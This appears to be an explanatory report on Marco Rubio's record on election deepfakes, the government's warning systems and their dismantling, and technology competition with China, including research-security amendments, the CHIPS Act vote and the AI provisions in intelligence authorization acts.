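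The recording came out almost exactly when Rubio had predicted, but the evidence that it decided the election is weaker. Michal Šimečka's party won about 18 percent of the vote, against about 23 percent for the winner, which is not a very close result. The exit polls that had put his party ahead don't show that the recording cost it the election, as some people claimed, because pollsters interview people after they have voted, and by then the recording had been out for two days. In *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argued that the focus on the recording had drawn attention away from older causes, including Slovaks' deep distrust of institutions and years of pro-Russian messages from their own politicians. Haines did not tell the committee who had made the recording.

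The American midterms did not really test Rubio's claim. Talarico, a favourite target of both Russian and domestic fakes, beat Paxton by 12 points (Mesa, 2026, *How Talarico beat Musk's millions in Texas*). After the election, Javaid (2026) covered the domestic advertisements under the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about both domestic and foreign fakes, and added that the real harm may have been to trust. But a candidate can win by 12 points and still have lost votes to a fake. The Russian videos also came out two weeks before election day, which left time for a reply.

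Rubio said only that a late fake *could* change a result, which is plausible for a handful of very close races. In November 2018, four months after his Heritage speech, Rick Scott won the other Senate seat in Rubio's state, Florida, by 10,033 votes out of about 8.2 million. Each voter who switches sides moves the margin by two, so the outcome would have reversed if roughly 5,000 people, about six in every 10,000 voters, had switched. A fake that persuaded so few people would appear ineffective in any experiment, and no opinion poll could detect its effect, so the claim will be extremely hard to prove or disprove in any one of these races.

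### The fake Rubio

Rubio became a target himself after he left the Senate. In the spring of 2025, someone circulated a fake video in which he appeared to say he wanted to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink satellite internet. Ukrainian officials had to rebut it.

In June 2025 an impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" and used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style, according to a State Department cable that the Washington Post reported on the following month. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two of them. The department thought the aim was probably to get information or access to accounts. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. The department did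 not publicly name a culprit.

The case supports Rubio's general claim that deepfakes threaten national security as well as elections, although his examples had all been public videos. A private message to a minister may work better than a public video because it needs to fool only one person, while any of a video's millions of viewers might spot the fake. But it is also easier to defend against, because the minister's staff can call the State Department to check.

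### Who would tell the voters?

By 2024 Rubio's focus had shifted from deepfakes to the government's response to them. At a committee hearing on 15 May 2024, he asked the witnesses to imagine a convincing fake video of a congressional candidate saying something racist, released 72 hours before election day. He asked who "is in charge of letting people know this thing is fake". The National Hurricane Center warns everybody when a hurricane approaches, he said, and Republicans and Democrats alike take precautions, but he did not know who would do the same for an election. (The printed transcript, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections* (2025), has the correct hearing date on its cover but "February 23, 2024" inside.)

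He also doubted people would believe the warning. Supporters of whichever candidate gained from the fake would accuse the government of interfering in the election. His example was an October 2020 letter in which former intelligence officials said the story of Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation. It wasn't one, and Rubio said part of the country now believed the intelligence community had interfered.

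Rubio pressed the point by citing a CNN report on an exercise in which officials had to respond to a Chinese deepfake of a Senate candidate destroying ballots. According to the report, nobody had volunteered to tell the public. Haines, who had not attended, said she understood that the account was inaccurate. She said she could make the announcement herself, but that a state or local official might sometimes be better placed to speak first. When Rubio asked who would decide, she pointed to the "notification framework", a group drawn from several agencies.

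Rubio had got no real answer from Evanina in 2018. This time he got one, but it had two gaps. The first was speed. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, called the framework "a bureaucratic nightmare", and Haines replied that it could reach a decision within 48 hours, which in Rubio's scenario would leave one day before the polls opened. The second gap was domestic fakes. Jim Risch asked who would correct a false claim by Americans, and Haines said that judging former officials' statements was not her job. Warner thought that a proven domestic falsehood would probably fall to the FBI. King wanted the government to reveal when something came from a foreign source and let voters judge the content, rather than act as "the truth police".

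The process worked reasonably well that autumn. On 24 October 2024 a video appeared to show a worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. County officials responded first, as Haines had suggested, and called it fake the same day. The next day the FBI, Haines's office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections, said Russians had made it.

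### The offices that closed

The federal government dismantled much of this system in 2025. In February Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put employees who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In August Tulsi Gabbard, Haines's successor, announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its remaining work elsewhere. Haines had told the committee that this office organised the intelligence community's work on election threats.

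Rubio made one of these decisions himself when, as Secretary of State, he closed the department's office for countering foreign information manipulation on 16 April 2025. The office had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, which lost its legal authority in December 2024 when Congress did not renew it. Rubio said the office had cost taxpayers more than $50 million a year and had used the money to silence and censor Americans. Conservatives had complained for years about the center's grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rated several right-leaning American news sites as likely sources of disinformation.

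James Rubin, who had led the center under Biden, called the closure a form of unilateral disarmament in an information war with Russia and China. The center's defenders said it worked against foreign propaganda abroad, had no power to remove anyone's posts, and had funded the British group for work outside the United States.

Rubio's decision to close the office fits his worry in 2024 that Americans would see official warnings as partisan. But at the hearing he had asked for a responsible body whose credibility the government would protect, and he did not replace the office. Closing it probably made little difference to the midterms, because the office dealt with audiences abroad. The cuts that other officials made at the FBI, CISA and Gabbard's office mattered more for American voters.

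In October 2026, researchers at Clemson and at private companies attributed the Talarico videos to Russia within days, and X suspended some of the accounts. CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the videos. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reported that Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology described a sizable gap in communication between AI companies and local election officials. The public learned the intelligence agencies' conclusions from Warner and Himes, two Democrats who described a classified report while Russian videos were attacking Democratic candidates. This gave Republican voters inclined to distrust the warning the same reason to do so that Rubio had described two years earlier.

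## What did Rubio do about technology competition with China, and what did the committee enact?

In May 2018, Rubio asked William Evanina about China before asking him about deepfakes, and Rubio's work over the next six years followed the China questions more closely. He first asked whether Evanina would use a ZTE phone. Evanina said he wouldn't, and wouldn't recommend one to anyone in a sensitive job, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's transcript. Rubio said that China used its telecommunications companies for espionage and that their executives had to cooperate.

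He then turned to Made in China 2025. He said China was trying to dominate the top industries of the century by stealing intellectual property, reverse-engineering products and acquiring technology through transfers, rather than by having better ideas. Foreign companies often had to accept these transfers as a condition of doing business in China. He argued that this threatened national security because the military depends on private industry for its technology, just as it depends on shipyards and aircraft makers. Evanina agreed, and said "our economic security is our national security".

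A country that can no longer make its own ships or chips has a military problem whether or not its rival got ahead through theft. But the remedy depends on the cause, because better security helps much more if China is winning by stealing than if it is winning through subsidies and scale.

Democrats raised similar concerns. The Commerce Department had recently cut ZTE off from American technology for illegally shipping American goods to Iran and North Korea, and President Trump had just said he was working with China's president to get the company back into business. Warner objected to using a security threat as a bargaining chip in trade talks. Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich also pressed Evanina on the same subject.

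### Two reports on Made in China 2025

Rubio's first long treatment of the subject was *Made in China 2025 and the Future of American Industry*, a February 2019 report by the staff of the Senate Small Business Committee, which he chaired. The staff asked what would happen if China made expensive goods as well as cheap consumer goods, since supporters of trade with China had expected America to sell the expensive ones. They argued that a government cannot stay neutral when other states compete for valuable industries, because "'Not choosing' is a choice", according to excerpts the committee released.

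IndustryWeek reported that Rubio proposed restricting and taxing Chinese investment in the United States and raising import duties on goods from industries that Beijing supported. Hammond (2019), in *Marco Rubio Wants a National Innovation Strategy*, was more interested in the suggestion that America should have an innovation plan as ambitious as China's, an unusual suggestion for a committee with a Republican chairman.

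Critics of import duties usually object that American companies and consumers pay much of the cost, and that the other country retaliates against American exporters. Rubio answered that cheap goods are a poor measure of success. He called markets and trade "tools for good", but thought they should serve national priorities, above all stable and well-paid work. This position is coherent, although it implies that the duties have a cost.

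China was also less advanced in 2019 than the warnings suggested. At his hearing on the report later that month, Rubio asked where China had already overtaken the United States. The economist Brad Setser replied that "in general China still lags", according to the Senate Small Business Committee.

Rubio's office returned to the question five years later in *The World China Made* (2024). His staff judged that China could credibly claim to lead the world in four of the plan's ten sectors: electric vehicles, energy and power generation, shipbuilding, and high-speed rail. China had made substantial progress in five more, including semiconductors and biotechnology, and had fallen short only in agricultural machinery. The staff also updated a 2019 comparison of Chinese and American exports in 32 groups of high-value goods. China's share had nearly matched the American share by 2017 and had since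 passed it.

*Made in China 2025* (2025), a later study by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, mostly supports this picture. The staff found that China had broadly met its own targets in about half of the sectors and made significant gains in most of the others. Semiconductors were among the sectors where it fell short. China had aimed to make half of the chips it used by 2020, but made only 16.6 percent. However, its share of world capacity for older types of chip, which go into cars and most other electronics, rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023.

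The commission's staff explained China's successes differently from the way Rubio had in 2018. They listed forced technology transfer among China's methods, but they credited the successes mainly to long-term government support, supply chains under one company's control, and large-scale production. China was already on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment before the plan began. Rubio's staff had moved some way towards this view by 2024. They wrote that a purely defensive strategy, meant to stop China from taking American technology, was "outdated" because it assumed America was still ahead.

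### Screening people who receive research money

In May 2021 the Senate debated the Endless Frontier Act, a bill to spend about $190 billion on research and technology, largely to compete with China. Rubio, by then vice chairman, offered an amendment that would have required the Director of National Intelligence, the head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the FBI director to certify that each recipient of the money had enough protection against foreign governments. Applicants would have had to disclose ten years of foreign funding, any support from a Chinese-owned entity, and any part in a foreign government's program for recruiting scientists. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Risch, Rubio, Colleagues Push Amendment to Protect American Research from China* lists six Republican cosponsors, all of whom sat with Rubio on the Intelligence Committee.

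Rubio told the Senate there was no point in spending so much on research if China was going to steal it. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, replied that the bill already had enough safeguards and that the intelligence director had more urgent work, such as protecting pipelines from hackers, than talking to universities about their investments. The Senate rejected the amendment by 55 votes to 40 (The Washington Times, 2021). The bill passed 68 to 32 on 8 June (Wagner, *Senate Approves Bipartisan Research Competitiveness Bill*). Rubio opposed it, and American Bridge, a Democratic campaign group, attacked him for doing so (*Johnson, Rubio Vote to Make China Great Again*, 2021).

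Scientists had a more serious objection than Cantwell's, which was about workload. American research depends on open publication and on foreign-born researchers, many of them from China. From 2018 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which prosecuted some academics for hiding Chinese funding or appointments. Several of those cases collapsed, including the one against Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineer at MIT, in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the next month, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias. If Chinese-born scientists think ordinary collaboration could get them investigated, some will leave, and China may gain more from their return than it would have from spying on them.

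Rubio thought the greater danger was doing too little. In a statement that Vote Smart reproduces, he accused the Biden Justice Department of not taking Chinese espionage seriously. He said that protecting publicly funded research "starts by prosecuting those who lie about their affiliations to the Chinese Communist Party". That is a reasonable answer for people who did lie, but it doesn't help scientists whom prosecutors wrongly accuse or who disclosed everything and still lost a grant.

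His amendment was in some ways fairer than the prosecutions, because every applicant would have had to answer the same questions in advance. It would also have been very broad, requiring three government security officials with heavy workloads to vouch for each recipient, whether the money was for quantum computing or for work of no interest to foreign intelligence services.

### The vote against the chips bill

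The semiconductor and research parts of the 2021 bill became the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, which provided $52.7 billion for making and researching chips in America. Rubio voted against this too, although he supported its purpose. He told a television interviewer that American companies could not compete without government help because China subsidised its chipmakers. But he said the bill had a "massive loophole" that would let companies take the money and still build chips in China, and that its protections against theft had become weaker, according to Fox Business' *Marco Rubio warns chips bill has loopholes that benefit China*.

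Two weeks after the vote, Rubio defended it to semiconductor executives near Orlando. Florida Politics reported that he said big chip companies had weakened the security rules to suit their business model. He also said that the government sometimes had to override the market, and that chips were a good example.

The loophole was narrower than Rubio implied. The law barred companies that took the money from substantially expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years, but they could keep their existing plants there and, within limits, make older chips for the Chinese market. The evidence better supports his claim that American companies needed subsidies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission estimated that China's state-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion by 2024, roughly three times the American funding.

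The vote also separated Rubio from colleagues who agreed with him about China. Warner and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican who also sat on the committee, had introduced the original CHIPS for America Act in 2020, according to Cornyn's office. Warner voted to advance the 2022 bill, while Rubio and Tom Cotton were among the 32 senators who voted against advancing it, according to the U.S. Senate's roll call. Rubio wanted America to build its own industry as well as guard its secrets, but he preferred no subsidy to one with weak safeguards.

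### Rubio on AI

Rubio set out his views on AI in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, in a Washington Examiner article, *America isn’t ready for the era of AI national security threats*. He opened with a deepfake of Ukraine's president announcing a surrender to Russia. (He dated it to March 2023, but it appeared in March 2022.) Viewers had quickly recognised it as a fake, but he warned that later ones would be harder to spot. He thought China, Russia, Iran, criminals and terrorists were already using such tools or planning to.

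Rubio gave two reasons why America was unprepared. Hardly anyone in government understood AI, because the experts worked at the companies that built it. He also did not trust officials to regulate AI even if they came to understand it, because he believed Democrats had used the word "disinformation" to suppress opinions they disliked. He wanted the government to work with technology companies to make democracies more resilient to foreign influence, but he proposed no specific law or programme. He ended with China, writing that AI would help determine whether "a tyrannical regime" dominated the century.

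That summer he and Warner appeared together at an intelligence conference. Asked about AI and quantum computing, Rubio said, "I don't know if we're investing enough in those capabilities." According to MeriTalk, Warner named semiconductors, satellites, synthetic biology and advanced energy as fields where Chinese dominance would threaten national security, and complained that the Pentagon did a "crummy job" of turning inventions into properly funded programmes.

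The committee held a public hearing on AI on 19 September 2023. Rubio was delayed, so Warner opened it alone. Warner worried that when American companies publish the details of their best models, including the trained weights that make them work, foreign governments can use them for military and intelligence purposes. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published its models, largely disagreed. He told the senators that the free exchange of papers, code and models had given America its lead, and that openness would make the technology safer and speed its development (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

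LeCun had an obvious commercial interest, and he accepted that some models should stay closed. But his argument applies to Rubio's China policy generally. Any barrier that keeps Chinese engineers from American research also slows Americans who would have built on the same work. Whether the barrier is worthwhile depends on who would make better use of the research, which probably varies by technology.

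### What the yearly acts contained

The committee itself acted on technology mostly through the yearly Intelligence Authorization Acts. Many provisions required the agencies to study something or write a policy. Rubio led or co-led the committee for the acts below and for the fiscal 2022 act, which Congress passed in March 2022.

| Fiscal year | Technology provision | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
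| 2021 | Secure 5G networks; foreign attempts to compromise telecommunications; Chinese influence operations | Committee bill, June 2020. Congress passed a version of the bill that December |
| 2023 | Faster purchase and adoption of emerging technology; protection of the agencies' grants from foreign theft | Law, December 2022 |
| 2024 | Policies for how the agencies acquire and use AI; closer attention to Chinese efforts to dominate supply chains for AI, biotechnology and energy | Committee bill, June 2023, and final text, December 2023 |
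| 2024 | Protection of the national laboratories from foreign spying | Committee bill; absent from the summary of the final text |
| 2024 | An innovation board, and a plan for a unit to bring in commercial technology | Final text; absent from the summary of the committee bill |
| 2025 | An AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Committee bill, May 2024; apparently kept in the final law |
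| 2025 | Limits on visitors to the national laboratories | Committee bill; a narrower version became law in the annual defence act |

The 5G provision favoured open standards, which let equipment from different manufacturers work together, so a phone company could buy from several suppliers instead of relying on one, such as China's Huawei. In January 2020, Rubio had cosponsored a separate bill with Warner and Burr to pay for this kind of equipment. Congress created a fund for this purpose in the next defence act and eventually put $1.5 billion into it through the CHIPS and Science Act, which Rubio opposed.

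The bill's provision for an AI Security Center gave a legal basis to a center that already existed. The NSA had announced one by that name in September 2023, eight months before the committee approved the bill.

### Who was behind the provisions?

The fiscal 2021 bill passed the committee 14 to 1 on 3 June 2020, sixteen days after Rubio became acting chairman, so staff must have written most of it under Burr. In the committee's announcement (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2020), Rubio spoke of threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and only Warner mentioned 5G.

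Afterwards, Warner still mostly emphasized technology and Rubio hostile states. When the committee passed the FY24 Intelligence Authorization Act, Warner mentioned technological competition with China, while Rubio described China and Russia as colluding against the United States (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the FY24 Intelligence Authorization Act*, 2023). Both made similar statements when the final text passed the Senate (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rubio Praise Passage of Intel Authorization Act*, 2023). In May 2024, Warner spoke of AI, biotechnology and energy, and Rubio of hostile states and the national laboratories, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner. The exception came in December 2022, when Rubio praised the FY23 act's "emerging technology capabilities", though as a means of "countering Communist China" (Office of Senator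 Mark Warner, *Warner & Rubio Praise Passage of FY23 Intelligence Authorization Act*, 2022).

These press statements show what each senator wanted to be associated with, which may differ from what he wrote. They do fit the rest of the record, since Warner had introduced the chips bill and Rubio had tried to attach security conditions to research money.

Rubio's influence is easiest to see in two provisions. The protection for grants in the fiscal 2023 act resembles his failed 2021 amendment but covers only money from the intelligence agencies. It may well have come from him, although six other Republicans on the committee had backed the same idea. The evidence of his influence is stronger for the laboratory restrictions, because he alone sponsored an amendment on that subject in 2024. Congress enacted a version that covered the nuclear weapons laboratories and production plants but not the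 Energy Department's other laboratories.

Some of the AI provisions may have originated outside the committee. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and in March 2021 the commission's members urged the intelligence agencies to adopt AI much faster. The fiscal 2023 and 2024 acts also aimed to speed adoption. But many other people were calling for this by then, and the committee's leaders did not credit the commission in their announcements.

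### After Rubio left

Tom Cotton, who succeeded Warner as chairman, continued most of this work. In the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed that the AI Security Center set up a place to test AI security with leading AI companies, and that the government publish a yearly report on China's economic and technological power. The committee also proposed extending the visitor restrictions to all of the national laboratories, as Rubio had originally sought.

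Cotton was less committed to the new offices. The same bill would have abolished the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, which grew out of the plan in the fiscal 2024 act. That attempt presumably failed, because the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) proposed closing the unit again.

The fiscal 2027 bill has a separate title on AI, with eleven sections. They include assessments of the risks of exporting AI technology, a review of how the agencies use AI to help choose military targets, and a ban on certain AI models on the agencies' systems. According to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026), the House intelligence committee also made AI a priority in the version it approved in July 2026.

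On 2 June 2026, Rubio testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as Secretary of State. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked whether export controls on the machines that make semiconductors were critical to keeping America's advantage over China, and Rubio agreed that they were. Some evidence supports this view. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission thought American and allied controls had probably delayed China's advanced chip industry, and noted that in 2023 Chinese manufacturers could meet only 9.6 percent of their country's demand for one advanced class of these machines.

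Rubio said America led the world in AI but that the lead was "not irreversible" (Ramirez Uribe, 2026, *Rubio says AI advancements could 'destabilize societies all over the world'*). He then raised a danger he had left out of his 2023 article. AI would make many workers more productive, he said, but it would also eliminate some white-collar jobs, and the resulting political pressure could destabilise societies around the world.
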